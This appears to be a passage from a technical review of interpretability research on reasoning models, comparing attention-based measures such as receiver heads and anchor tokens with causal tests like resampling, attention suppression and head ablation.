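Secondary attention sinks are an obvious alternative explanation, since they can form in any sentence of a trace, and the numbers for Qwen fit quite well. Wong and colleagues found two to three secondary sinks per trace in a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which has 48 layers, like the model Bogdan and colleagues studied, and is probably the same one. In a trace of 144 sentences, two equal outliers give a kurtosis of 70 and three give 46. The sinks appeared at layer 22 and lasted for up to 22 layers, a range that includes layer 36, where Bogdan and colleagues found their main example of a receiver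 head. The agreement of 0.45 between random heads is also what one would expect if many heads attended to the same few sinks.

The hypothesis might also explain why the two base-model comparisons disagree. Wong and colleagues found no secondary sinks in a DeepSeek reasoning model built on Llama, and reasoning training made no difference to receiver heads in Llama. Counting the secondary sinks that form in the base Qwen model on these traces would help test the hypothesis. If the base model has as many as the reasoning model, they can't account for the factor of 1.8 unless they also attract less attention in the base model.

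But R1-Distill-Llama-8B also has receiver heads, and they favour the same kinds of sentences. Secondary sinks can't explain those heads, although a full stop or line break that becomes a sink in the early layers might. Also, some secondary sinks are digits, so if they caused the pattern, calculations should score high, but calculations score lowest. Averaging over long sentences could hide some of this effect. Secondary sinks might therefore explain some broadcasting sentences in Qwen models, but probably not all of them.

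Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by replacing each attention weight with its value-weighted contribution before averaging, or by changing a sentence's wording while keeping its position, length and punctuation. The table shows what each explanation predicts, using Fesser and colleagues' distinction between sinks that switch a head off and sinks that send the same vector everywhere.

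| Test | The sentence's content matters | No-op sink | Broadcast sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use value-weighted contributions | Score stays high | Score collapses | Score stays high |
| Change the meaning at the same position | Attention probably changes | Attention stays | Attention stays |
| Insert value vectors from another trace | Later predictions change | Little effect | Little effect |

Value weighting alone can't answer the question, because a broadcast sink would also pass that test. In the rewording test, the replacement has to be a different kind of sentence, because a head that attends to plans might attend just as strongly to a new plan in the same position.

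Bogdan and colleagues ran neither test. They did generate 100 new continuations from each point in a trace to see how the answers changed, many beginning with a sentence that differs in meaning from the original. The same continuations could show whether receiver heads still attend to that position.

Some top heads may be inactive, which needs a separate check. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that looking only for attention sinks on the first token misses more than 7% of inactive heads on average. A head that concentrates its attention on a line break mid-trace could be one of these, and kurtosis would rank it highly.

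### Preplan tokens and anchor tokens

Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions with different measures in *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (a different Li from the one who studied how sinks form), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They analyzed individual tokens instead of sentences, mainly in Qwen3-4B-Base answering school mathematics problems.

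The researchers first sort heads by how far back they look on average:

$$d_h=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t\in R}\sum_{s\le t}A^{h}_{t,s}\,(t-s)$$

where $R$ contains the positions of the model's response. The 30% of heads with the shortest distances are "local" and the 30% with the longest are "global". They average the attention maps within each group and calculate one measure from each.

Windowed Average Attention Distance, or WAAD, comes from the local heads. It is the average distance that a token looks back, with every distance capped at $W$ tokens:

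$$\text{WAAD}_t=\sum_{s\le t}\bar A^{\text{loc}}_{t,s}\,\min(t-s,\,W)$$

With $W$ = 10, a token that gives 0.7 of its attention to the previous token, 0.2 to one five tokens back and 0.1 to one 200 tokens back has a WAAD of 0.7 + 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.7. Without the cap, the most distant token would raise the figure to 21.7. WAAD is low in the middle of a stock phrase such as "by the way" and tends to peak where a new phrase begins.

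Future Attention Influence, or FAI, comes from the global heads. It is the average attention that a token receives from later tokens within a chosen range:

$$\text{FAI}_s=\frac{1}{|T(s)|}\sum_{t\in T(s)}\bar A^{\text{glob}}_{t,s}$$

Here $T(s)$ contains the response positions in that range. FAI is close to the receiver-head score, but for single tokens and without kurtosis.

Li and colleagues describe a rhythm in which the model first attends further back to write an introductory "preplan" token, then writes an "anchor" token that later tokens keep attending to. The tendency is moderate. In 70 problems, 52.5% of FAI peaks coincided with a WAAD peak or came just after one, compared with 36.9% by chance. The model was also less certain of the next token at WAAD peaks, where entropy averaged 0.36, compared with 0.24 overall.

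FAI peaks calculated from receiver heads coincided with peaks from global heads 60.8% of the time, compared with 22.4% expected by chance. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the two ways of choosing heads support each other. Peaks from a random set of heads would be a better baseline, since Bogdan and colleagues found that even random heads overlap substantially in which sentences they attend to.

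The sorting rule also has a problem, because heads that attend mostly to the first token can have a very large average distance. At position 400, a head that gives 90% of its attention to the first token and 10% to the previous one has an average distance of 359. A head that gives all its attention to a key statement 200 tokens back has an average of 200. The global group may therefore contain many heads that are mostly idle.

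The two papers also differ on what attracts attention. Tokens with high FAI typically hold intermediate results, while receiver heads give calculations very little attention. Averaging over sentences may explain some of this difference, since one important number in a long calculation raises FAI at that token but barely raises the sentence's score. Li and colleagues also found that commas, full stops and line breaks consistently attracted extra attention across many heads and layers. They suggest that models gather and pass on information at these boundaries, but attention sinks would produce the same pattern.

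### Swapping a token in place

Li and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the rewording test. At positions with high or low FAI, they replaced the token with a likely alternative from the model's predictions and had the model continue from there. They then measured the overlap between the content words of the old and new continuations, from 0 for none to 1 for identical sets. Overlap averaged 0.534 after changes at high-FAI positions and 0.631 after changes at low-FAI positions. The high-FAI change had the larger effect in about 87% of trials.

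In one example, the response opened with a plan to work out how much someone spends on yogurt. Replacing "much" with "many" made the model use a different method but reach the same answer, with an overlap of 0.383. Replacing "much" with "long" made the model answer a different question, and the overlap fell to 0.255. Replacing "over" with "in", at a low-FAI position a few words later, left the rest of the response unchanged.

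These changes aren't well matched, because "long" turns the sentence into a different question, whereas "over 30 days" and "in 30 days" mean the same thing. The experiment would be more convincing if the replacements at high-FAI and low-FAI positions changed the meaning equally.

Li and colleagues also remark that the model often still attended to the same position after a seemingly minor change. A sink would produce this pattern, but so would a reasoning step that still depends on the opening question. They base the remark on looking at examples and report no count.

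### Rewarding the anchors during training

Li and colleagues then used the two measures to change how a model learns. Their starting point was GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning for reasoning models. The model writes several answers to a problem, and each answer $i$ gets a reward $r_i$, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The training signal compares it with the group:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

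If two answers out of eight are correct, every token in a correct answer normally receives a signal of 1.73, and every token in an incorrect one receives −0.58. Li and colleagues multiplied this signal by 1.5 at selected tokens, so an anchor in a correct answer received 2.60. They tried this for preplan tokens, for the 40% of tokens with the highest FAI, and for a combination in which part of the bonus for an easily predicted anchor goes to the preplan token before it.

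The table shows average scores on five sets of competition problems. The lengths are the limits used in training.

| Tokens given extra weight | Qwen3-4B, 1,000 tokens | Qwen3-8B, 1,000 tokens | Qwen3-4B, 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1 | 39.4 | 44.8 |
| Random | 37.1 | 39.6 | 44.7 |
| Those the model was least certain of | 37.2 | 40.1 | 44.5 |
| Preplan tokens (WAAD) | 38.6 | 41.3 | 47.2 |
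| Anchor tokens (FAI) | 38.2 | 42.1 | 47.1 |
| Combination | 39.2 | 43.2 | 47.3 |

The controls suggest that attention identifies tokens that are more useful for training. Extra weight on random tokens had almost no effect, and in the 8B model, extra weight on the 40% of tokens with the lowest FAI reduced the score to 33.1. Applying the combined method to all tokens gave 39.8, so a larger training signal alone doesn't explain the gain.

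On other tasks, less of the improvement comes from the attention measures. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, the combination raised accuracy from 83.9% to 93.5%, but random tokens raised it to 89.3%, more than half of the gain.

The benefit also depended on which heads and layers supplied the attention. The 4B model scored 38.2 when anchors were chosen using global heads and 36.7, slightly below ordinary training, when they were chosen using all heads. The combination scored 39.2 with attention from the middle third of the layers but 36.4 with attention from the top third, even though the peaks from receiver heads and global heads coincided most often in the top third.

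Little of the gain can be attributed to receiver heads, because the training runs measured FAI over a different range, counting attention from tokens 10 to 100 places later. Sentences in Bogdan and colleagues' traces average about 29 tokens, so receiver-head scores count attention from roughly 117 tokens onward, about where the FAI range ends. When Li and colleagues extended the range to the end of the response, the average score for anchor tokens fell from 38.2 to 37.4, close to the 37.1 of ordinary training. The attention that helped most came from the next few sentences.

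## Whether attention agrees with causal tests of importance

Giving heavily attended tokens extra weight in training can improve a model, but this doesn't show that any finished trace depended on those tokens. A researcher who sees a head concentrate on a sentence and concludes that the reasoning depends on it relies on four premises:

1. The head concentrates its attention on that sentence.
2. The attention weight reflects how much information the head moves from the sentence.
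3. Later computation uses that information.
4. The use changes the later reasoning or the answer.

A head can attend strongly to a token without affecting the answer. The token can be a line break whose value vector is close to zero, so the head moves almost no information. The head can also move a number that no later layer uses. Or a later layer can use the number, but the answer stays the same because the number appears again in the trace twenty sentences later.

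An attention map is direct evidence only that a head concentrates on a sentence. Researchers can test whether the sentence affects what the model writes next by changing the trace, but this doesn't show which heads produced the effect. To check whether the sentences that heads concentrate on are also the ones that affect the output, researchers have to compare the two kinds of evidence sentence by sentence.

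### An older dispute about attention

Before reasoning models existed, researchers debated whether attention shows which inputs affect a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied recurrent networks that used an attention layer to classify texts and answer questions. They compared the attention each word received with how much the output changed when they removed the word, and the two often correlated only weakly. They also found that shuffling the attention weights, or replacing them with very different ones, often barely changed the prediction. Both results challenge the premise that attention to a word changes the answer.

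Wiegreffe and Pinter objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had picked the alternative weights separately for each text, whereas a real model has to produce its weights for all texts with one set of parameters. When they trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention, very different weights were harder to find. They also found that making all the weights equal hardly affected accuracy on some datasets, so those datasets couldn't be used to test whether attention explains anything.

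In another test, they gave the trained attention weights to a simpler network that processed each word separately. It did better with these weights than with weights it had learned itself, so the trained weights held information about which words were useful. This result supports the premises that weights reflect information and that models use it, but it doesn't show that a particular prediction depended on a particular word.

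Jain and Wallace expected a good explanation to rule out alternatives, while Wiegreffe and Pinter thought that several explanations could be valid. For a reasoning trace, researchers can ask the narrower question of whether attention to a sentence predicts how the answer changes when they change that sentence. But a transformer with 1,920 heads has many more routes for the same information than the recurrent networks in those two papers, so attention in any one head is a weaker guide to what the answer depends on.

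### Forcing an early answer

The simplest causal test interrupts the model. Bogdan and colleagues stopped a trace after each sentence, added a phrase that begins a final answer, and collected 100 answers. They then compared the answers given just before and just after a sentence using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate:

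$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

When importance is measured by forced answers, calculations matter most, partly because a calculation can change the answer immediately, while a plan has no effect until the model carries it out. If a plan makes the right calculation almost certain ten sentences later, this measure attributes the whole effect to the calculation.

### Resampling a sentence

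Counterfactual importance avoids this problem by letting the model finish. The researchers generate 100 continuations from just after sentence $S_i$, and another 100 from just before it, in which the model writes a new sentence $T_i$ in its place. They keep only the replacements that differ in meaning from the original:

$$\text{importance}(S_i)=D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A'\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

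Here $A$ is the final answer with the original sentence and $A'$ is the final answer with a replacement. Suppose 90% of the continuations with the original sentence end in the answer 19 and 10% in 20, while the replacements lead to each answer half the time. The importance is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51.

Planning sentences and sentences that express uncertainty or backtrack have the highest counterfactual importance in both the Qwen and Llama models. Receiver heads attend strongly to both kinds, but also to sentences that check earlier work, which have lower counterfactual importance, so the two rankings agree only partly.

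In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) criticize the formula partly because it doesn't show whether a sentence helped or hurt. If the sentence in the example had reduced the share of 19s from 90% to 50%, its importance would still be positive, at 0.37. They also object that importance can rise because probability moves between two irrelevant wrong answers.

Bogdan and colleagues also point out that the estimate becomes unreliable when the model nearly always writes the same thing. They count a replacement as different if its similarity to the original is below 0.8 (1 means identical). This is the median for all such pairs, so about half of the replacements count as different overall. For a routine calculation, fewer than ten may do so, and the estimated importance then depends on a few unusual continuations.

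Resampling can also measure a sentence's effect on later sentences. The effect is the probability that a later sentence appears after the original sentence, minus the probability that it appears after a replacement. In a problem about how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book, the sentence "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" raised the probability of a later sentence about going through each step again by 0.32. A sentence that added up the 4s lowered the probability of rechecking the hundreds place by 0.22.

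### Suppressing attention to a sentence

Resampling measures a sentence's total effect, including everything that follows from it. Attention suppression aims for the direct effect. Bogdan and colleagues keep the text of the trace fixed, block all attention to one sentence in every head and layer, and record how much the predictions at later tokens change. For an earlier sentence $i$ and a later sentence $j$ with $n_j$ tokens, the effect is

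$$E_{i\to j}=\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{t\in j}\log D_t$$

where $D_t$ is the KL divergence between the predictions at token $t$ with and without suppression.

Because the text stays fixed, suppression can't show that the model would have taken a different approach without the sentence. It can also miss the importance of a sentence whose content the trace repeats, since later tokens can attend to the repetition.

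Suppression can also overstate importance. If the blocked sentence contains an attention sink, many heads lose the position they attend to when they have little to contribute, and their attention moves to ordinary tokens. Predictions may then change even though the sentence's content is irrelevant, much as Llama-2's predictions broke down when its first tokens left the cache. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that suppression puts the model in a situation it didn't encounter in training.

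The logarithm also affects the ranking. Suppose suppressing one sentence changes one of ten tokens strongly ($D_t$ = 1) and the other nine hardly at all (0.0001 each), while suppressing another changes all ten slightly (0.001 each). The average change is about 100 times larger in the first case. But the average base-10 logarithm is −3.6 in the first case and −3 in the second, so the formula ranks the second sentence higher.

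### Changing the numbers in a step

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, alter steps instead of removing them. They add small random amounts to the numbers in a step and force an early answer, measuring how far the model's confidence in its original answer changes. They do this twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The True-Thinking Score averages the two changes:

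$$\text{TTS}(s)=\tfrac12\big(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}|+|\Delta_{\text{altered}}|\big)$$

Suppose altering a step reduces confidence from 0.95 to 0.93 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.60 to 0.20 when they are altered too. The score is the average drop, (0.02 + 0.40)/2 = 0.21. With only the intact version, the step would look almost irrelevant, because the earlier steps already support the answer. Including the altered version makes the score less likely to understate a step's importance when other steps support the same answer.

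On MATH problems, nearly 60% of steps in Qwen3.6-35B and about 35% in Kimi-K2.6 scored 0.005 or less, meaning that altering them changed the model's confidence by half a percentage point or less on average. Zhao and colleagues call these steps decorative. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy in a Nemotron model, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

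"Decorative" is too strong a word for some of these steps. The method relies on forced answers, so it can miss a plan whose effect comes later, and plans often contain no numbers for it to alter. Zhao and colleagues say the score may not capture every causal pathway.

### Sentence 13

One trace shows how far these measures can diverge. Bogdan and colleagues asked a model how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first calculated 5 × 4 = 20, because each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits. But the leading 6 is 0110 in binary, and the initial zero doesn't count, so the correct answer is 19.

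When the researchers let the model finish from each point, its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12 as the reasoning moved toward 20. In sentence 13, the model suggested converting the number to decimal and working out the bits from there. Its chance of answering correctly then rose sharply, and no other sentence in the trace had higher counterfactual importance.

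Forcing the model to answer right after sentence 13 doesn't reveal this turning point, because the model has a better plan by then but hasn't converted anything, and the only answer in the trace is still 20. The True-Thinking Score would probably miss it for the same reason.

The replacements for sentence 13 show why the filter for meaning is needed. One was "Let me try converting the number to decimal first", which led to the right answer but makes the same suggestion as the original. Counting it as an alternative would make sentence 13 look less important. Another replacement began by converting the first digit to 0110 and led to a wrong answer, although the leading zero in 0110 is the reason the answer is 19.

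In sentence 12, the model decides to check its answer in case a leading zero affects the count. Blocking attention to this sentence had a marked effect on sentence 43, which gives the conflicting answer of 19, and on sentence 66, which explains the conflict by saying that leading zeros don't count. Bogdan and colleagues interpret this pattern as self-correction, in which a doubt leads the model to find a discrepancy and then resolve it.

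Copying, a simpler mechanism, could explain part of the link between sentences 12 and 66. Both mention leading zeros, so an induction head could use the earlier phrase to help predict the later one. Suppression would detect this copying whether or not the doubt in sentence 12 led the model to the explanation. Replacing sentence 12 with a doubt that doesn't mention zeros would help separate the effect of copying from the effect of the doubt.

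The receiver heads' attention divided the same trace into stages, such as setting up the conversion, calculating 419,430 and noticing the discrepancy. The conversion setup starts at sentence 13, which fits the resampling result. But the researchers chose this trace as an illustration and drew the stages themselves, so their correlations across all 20 traces are better evidence.

### How closely the measures agree

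To compare receiver heads with the causal tests, Bogdan and colleagues averaged each sentence's effects on later sentences, leaving out the nearest sentences as they did for attention. They ignored the sign of the resampling effects, so a sentence could score highly by making later sentences either more or less likely. The table gives rank correlations, calculated within each trace and then averaged.

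| Measures compared | Compared across | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver-head score and resampling | Sentences | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Receiver-head score and suppression | Sentences | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| Suppression and resampling | Pairs of sentences | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| Suppression and resampling | Pairs fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |

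Receiver-head scores correlate weakly but consistently with importance measured by resampling, with a positive correlation in 18 of the 20 traces. This result is more informative than the one for suppression, because an attention sink could raise both a sentence's receiver-head score and its suppression effect, whereas resampling doesn't interfere with the model's attention.

Noise in the measurements lowers such figures. With 100 continuations after the original sentence and 50 after different replacements, the standard error of a difference in probability can reach about 0.09. Many real effects are no larger than that. If two measures have reliabilities $r_x$ and $r_y$, the correlation a researcher observes is roughly

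$$\rho_{\text{observed}}\approx\rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_x\,r_y}$$

With reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, for example, a true correlation of 0.40 would appear as 0.22.

Suppression measures direct effects on fixed text, while resampling also includes indirect effects on text the model hasn't yet written, so the two wouldn't match completely even if both were measured perfectly. This difference may be why they agree better for sentences close together, where fewer indirect effects have built up.

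These points explain why the correlations are low, but they don't make receiver-head scores more useful for judging a particular sentence. If both measures followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.22 would mean that the higher-scoring of two sentences had the larger effect about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In a trace of 144 sentences, only two or three of the 14 highest-scoring sentences would be among the 14 with the largest effects, compared with one or two by chance. Even at a true correlation of 0.40, the higher-scoring sentence would have the larger effect in less than two-thirds of pairs.

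Part of the 0.22 correlation might also come from position, which affects receiver-head scores and could affect resampling. The correlation is with effects on later sentences, not on the final answer. A sentence can make the model recheck its work, and so strongly affect what follows, without changing the answer.

### Distance and discourse

In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) compared suppression with the links a reader would draw between steps. Human annotators labelled which earlier steps each step follows from, carries out, checks or contradicts in 31 traces. They agreed closely, and language models then labelled 1,260 more traces.

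On competition mathematics, suppression scores for QwQ-32B, a Qwen reasoning model, predicted these links better than chance, but not significantly better than linking each step to the nearest earlier ones. Distance alone could therefore explain most of the suppression results.

This test doesn't bear directly on receiver heads, because Lee and colleagues didn't examine them and receiver-head scores leave out the nearest sentences. The labels also don't show what the model's computation depends on, since a step may be worded as following from an earlier one when the model would have written it without that earlier step. The result does show that any measure of dependence between steps needs to be compared with the distance between them. The correlations between receiver heads and suppression lack this comparison.

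JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz found a similar pattern when they analyzed invented criminal cases for their legal-reasoning project. Most attention went to recent sentences, whatever their importance under resampling. The correlation between average attention and importance was 0.23, and most of the important sentences received less attention than average. Except in a few selected examples, the final verdict didn't attend especially to the important sentences either.

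The 0.23 measures something different from Bogdan and colleagues' 0.22, so it isn't a replication despite the similar value. The 0.23 is an ordinary correlation using average attention, while the 0.22 is a rank correlation using attention from receiver heads. The 0.23 also seems to come from a small Qwen model with five cases and only ten continuations per sentence, which makes the importance estimates very coarse.

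JeaniceK and colleagues also removed sentences and measured the change in later predictions. One long-range link joined two sentences 16 places apart, both containing "The prosecution says" and "the threshold". The researchers suspect that induction heads produce some of these links, as might have happened with the leading zeros in the base-16 trace. Different measures of importance overlapped very little across the sentences they examined. But they used different models for resampling and removal, so this isn't a fair test of whether the measures agree.

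Forced answers worked better on a criminal case than on the base-16 problem, because a model can weigh up a case at any point but has to do a conversion before it can give the result. Researchers asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for a verdict after every sentence and tracked how far it leaned towards guilty or innocent. It moved towards guilty after a sentence about the quantity of drugs, then back after the defendant's explanation.

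### Removing steps

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, propose another measure, AttriCoT. It removes each step in turn, records the average log-probability of every later step, and fits a linear model to the results:

$$\log P(y_t)\approx\gamma_t+\sum_{\tau<t}\beta_{\tau,t}\,I_\tau$$

Here $I_\tau$ is 1 if step $\tau$ is present and 0 if not, $\gamma_t$ is a constant, and $\beta_{\tau,t}$ is the importance of step $\tau$ for step $t$. The full model also includes parts of the question. In the basic version, $\beta_{\tau,t}$ is essentially how much the log-probability of step $t$ falls when step $\tau$ is missing.

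The methods were compared by removing the steps each one ranked highest, up to a fifth of the total, and measuring how much less likely the later text became. The table shows the results on school mathematics problems. A higher score means the method found steps with larger effects.

| Method | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231.0 | 216.7 | 138.6 | 166.6 |
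| Suppression, without the logarithm | 195.6 | 181.8 | 123.4 | 161.3 |
| Suppression, with the logarithm | 183.3 | 169.5 | 116.1 | 98.5 |
| Blocking attention in one layer (better of two versions) | 107.1 | 111.4 | 65.7 | 58.3 |

The test removes steps and measures the probability of the original text. AttriCoT ranks steps the same way, which gave it an advantage, so its lead over suppression is weaker evidence than it appears. On logic puzzles the gap was small, and suppression was slightly ahead for Qwen3-8B.

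The comparison between the two versions of suppression is fairer, and the version without the logarithm did better in all four models. Wei and colleagues note that Bogdan and colleagues specify the logarithm in their paper but omit it from their published code. Choosing a better version might raise the agreement between suppression and other measures.

Blocking attention in one layer scored far lower. This method zeroes attention to a step in a single layer and estimates the effect on the output while skipping most of the later layers. It therefore misses the other layers that attend to the step and much of what later layers do with the result. The low scores show that this kind of method captures little of a step's effect, even when the researchers pick the best layer, but they don't measure how much the attention weights themselves reveal.

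### Importance within one kind of sentence

Receiver heads favour some kinds of sentence over others, but Du and colleagues show how much importance can vary within one kind.

They measure importance as advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the probability that the model reaches its eventual answer from the trace so far, $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is that probability after it adds step $a$. In one geometry trace, the model wrote that it might have made an error in setting up the problem, and the advantage was zero. Later it wrote that it might have misplaced point A, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%, an advantage of 0.42. Both sentences begin "Alternatively, maybe" and would count as the same kind of sentence.

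Few steps had a clear effect. Du and colleagues ran 50 continuations from each point and counted a step as consequential if they were 95% confident that it changed the probability by more than 0.1. On the test problems, only 1.8% of steps written by Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning mode off met this standard. Testing each step separately would have produced many false positives, so Du and colleagues looked for lasting jumps in the probability across the whole trace.

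Language models couldn't reliably find these steps by reading the text. Even models trained for the task scored between 0.065 and 0.10 on correct solutions. A perfect score is 1, but noise in the labels limits the best possible score to between 0.51 and 0.64. The trained models scored about 0.3 on incorrect solutions, possibly because the decisive step is often the one that states the wrong answer.

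Du and colleagues tested text rather than attention, so a head could still carry information about importance that a reader can't get from the text. But a head that attends to every expression of doubt would give the two geometry sentences similar scores, although only one of them mattered. To show that receiver heads track importance, researchers would have to compare sentences of the same kind and check whether the important ones receive more attention.

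The kinds of steps that matter also vary between studies. When Qwen3-1.7B solved problems correctly with its reasoning mode on, the consequential steps were most often calculations and expressions of uncertainty. In the models Bogdan and colleagues studied, calculations had low counterfactual importance, and receiver heads attend little to them. The difference might come from the model, the measure or how the researchers divide a trace into steps.

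Advantage can also miss important steps. If a strong model always evaluates part of a logical expression correctly, that step has zero advantage, even though the answer would be wrong without it. Du and colleagues accept this because the step adds nothing to what the model was already likely to do. But a head that retrieves the step's result would still carry content the answer depends on, and resampling alone wouldn't reveal this.

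### Results in favour of attention

Some of the best practical evidence that attention indicates which steps matter comes from shortening traces. In *ThoughtFold*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) cut a correct trace back from the end as long as the model can still answer correctly, then remove steps from the middle. They rank the middle steps by the attention they receive from the answer's tokens in the model's middle layer, averaged over tokens. They count a shortened trace as a success only if at least three out of four continuations give the right answer. They then train the model to prefer the shorter traces.

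The table shows the effect on Qwen3-8B, averaged over five sets of mathematics and science problems.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 77.08% | 9,932 |
| Cut only the end of the trace | 78.68% | 6,628 |
| Also remove middle steps at random | 77.90% | 6,511 |
| Also remove middle steps with low attention | 79.00% | 5,874 |

Choosing which steps to remove by attention rather than at random raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points and saved another 637 tokens. Compared with cutting only the end, random removal lowered accuracy, while removal guided by attention raised it slightly. Attention from the answer therefore contains some information about which steps the model can do without.

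Choosing steps by attention accounts for only a small part of the reduction in tokens, since random removal achieved 84% of it. The check on the final answer guards against bad choices by either method. Liu and colleagues also didn't compare attention with keeping the steps nearest the end, which might do nearly as well because attention strongly favours recent text.

Zhao and colleagues looked at whether a model attends more to a step when it uses that step. They found a direction in the model's internal vectors that separates steps with high and low True-Thinking Scores. Adding this direction to a step's vectors made the model more likely to use the step and raised attention to it by an average of 193%. Subtracting it made the model more likely to ignore the step and reduced attention to it by 32%.

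Increasing attention directly had much less effect than adding the direction. In one test, the researchers took cases where the model gave the right answer despite an altered step and tried to make it follow the error. On average across three models and three sets of problems, adding the direction changed the answer in 40% of cases, compared with 11% for multiplying attention to the step by 100 in one layer and 6% for adding a random vector. In the reverse test, where the model had followed the error, blocking attention in one layer corrected the answer slightly less often than a random vector did (34% against 38%).

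Greater attention to a step therefore accompanies its use, but increasing attention in one layer is usually not enough to make the model use that step. This suggests that attention is more a sign of use than its cause, though the test is limited because the other layers could still read the step as before.

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) report a favourable result outside mathematics in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*. They trained models on stories that require theory of mind, or working out what characters believe or intend. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 89.1% accuracy on one set of stories after reinforcement learning with written reasoning, compared with 83.1% after training on answers alone. They conclude from visualizations of the model's attention that it learned to track the keywords and changes in the story that determine the right answer.

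Attention to the sentences a person would mark as important makes this account plausible, but those sentences determine the correct answer, and a model can attend to them without using them as a person would. Zhong and colleagues found this kind of problem in other collections of stories, which they excluded from their main experiments. In one, a model could answer up to 99% of the hardest questions, such as where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are, just by finding where the beans were when Nathan left the room. Both a model using that rule and a model that worked through what each character believed would attend to Nathan's departure.

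## What removing or restricting heads shows

To find out which heads carry the information an answer depends on, researchers have to remove heads, redirect them or limit how far back they can attend. If receiver heads carry plans and corrections through a trace, removing them should harm reasoning more than removing the same number of other heads.

### What an ablation has to get right

Ablating a head can go wrong in several ways, some of which Huang documented in GPT-2 small. One mistake is to zero a slice of the layer's output after the output matrix has mixed the heads. This was just as misleading in DistilGPT2, a smaller model, where the results had almost no correlation with those of a correct ablation (r = 0.001).

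The measure of performance must also be able to show a decline. GPT-2 got none of Huang's addition questions right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. On the copying task it was right 99.5% of the time, but it gave the correct word a typical probability of only about 44%. Removing one of the five most important heads cut this to about 29% on average. The correct word can still be the model's first choice at 29%, in which case log-probability falls but accuracy doesn't change.

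If researchers pick the most damaging heads and measure the damage on the same examples, some of the reported damage will be due to chance. Huang guards against this by using separate test examples. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same on both halves of the data (rank correlation 0.974), and the five chosen heads still did far more damage than the matched controls.

Even this doesn't show that the five heads are for copying. Removing them reduced log-probability by 0.139 more on copying than on arithmetic, but random sets of heads showed a gap at least that large fairly often (p = 0.078). With 500 examples, the gap shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). Three of the five heads are in the first layer, where no head can perform induction because induction requires the output of a head in an earlier layer. They may do general work that copying depends on.

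Zeroing a head's output also gives later layers an input that did not occur in training, which can itself harm the model's performance. Replacing the output with an average would have been a useful check, but Huang didn't run it.

### How a model makes up for a missing head

An ablation can also make an important head look unimportant, because later parts of the model may compensate for its absence. In *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), removing one attention layer caused another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so compensation can arise without training on missing parts.

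Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this compensation, called self-repair, for individual heads. They start from a head's direct effect, which is how much its output adds to the correct next token's score (its logit) without passing through any later component. Self-repair is the part of the loss that fails to appear:

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}$$

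where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Researchers replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text. Across several model families, the model partly compensated for the loss of many heads in the later layers. The amount of compensation varied greatly from token to token, and at some tokens the correct answer's score even rose after the ablation. So a researcher can't recover a head's true effect by multiplying the measured effect by a fixed factor.

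Possibly 30% of self-repair involves no other head or feed-forward network. Before a model computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller factor $S'$ and everything else gets larger. If nothing else reacts, the score changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

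Suppose $S/S'$ is 1.02, the correct token's score is 15 and the head contributed 0.5. The score changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Zeroing a head is especially prone to this problem. For one head in Pythia-160M, zeroing sometimes raised the correct token's score even though the head had been supporting that token.

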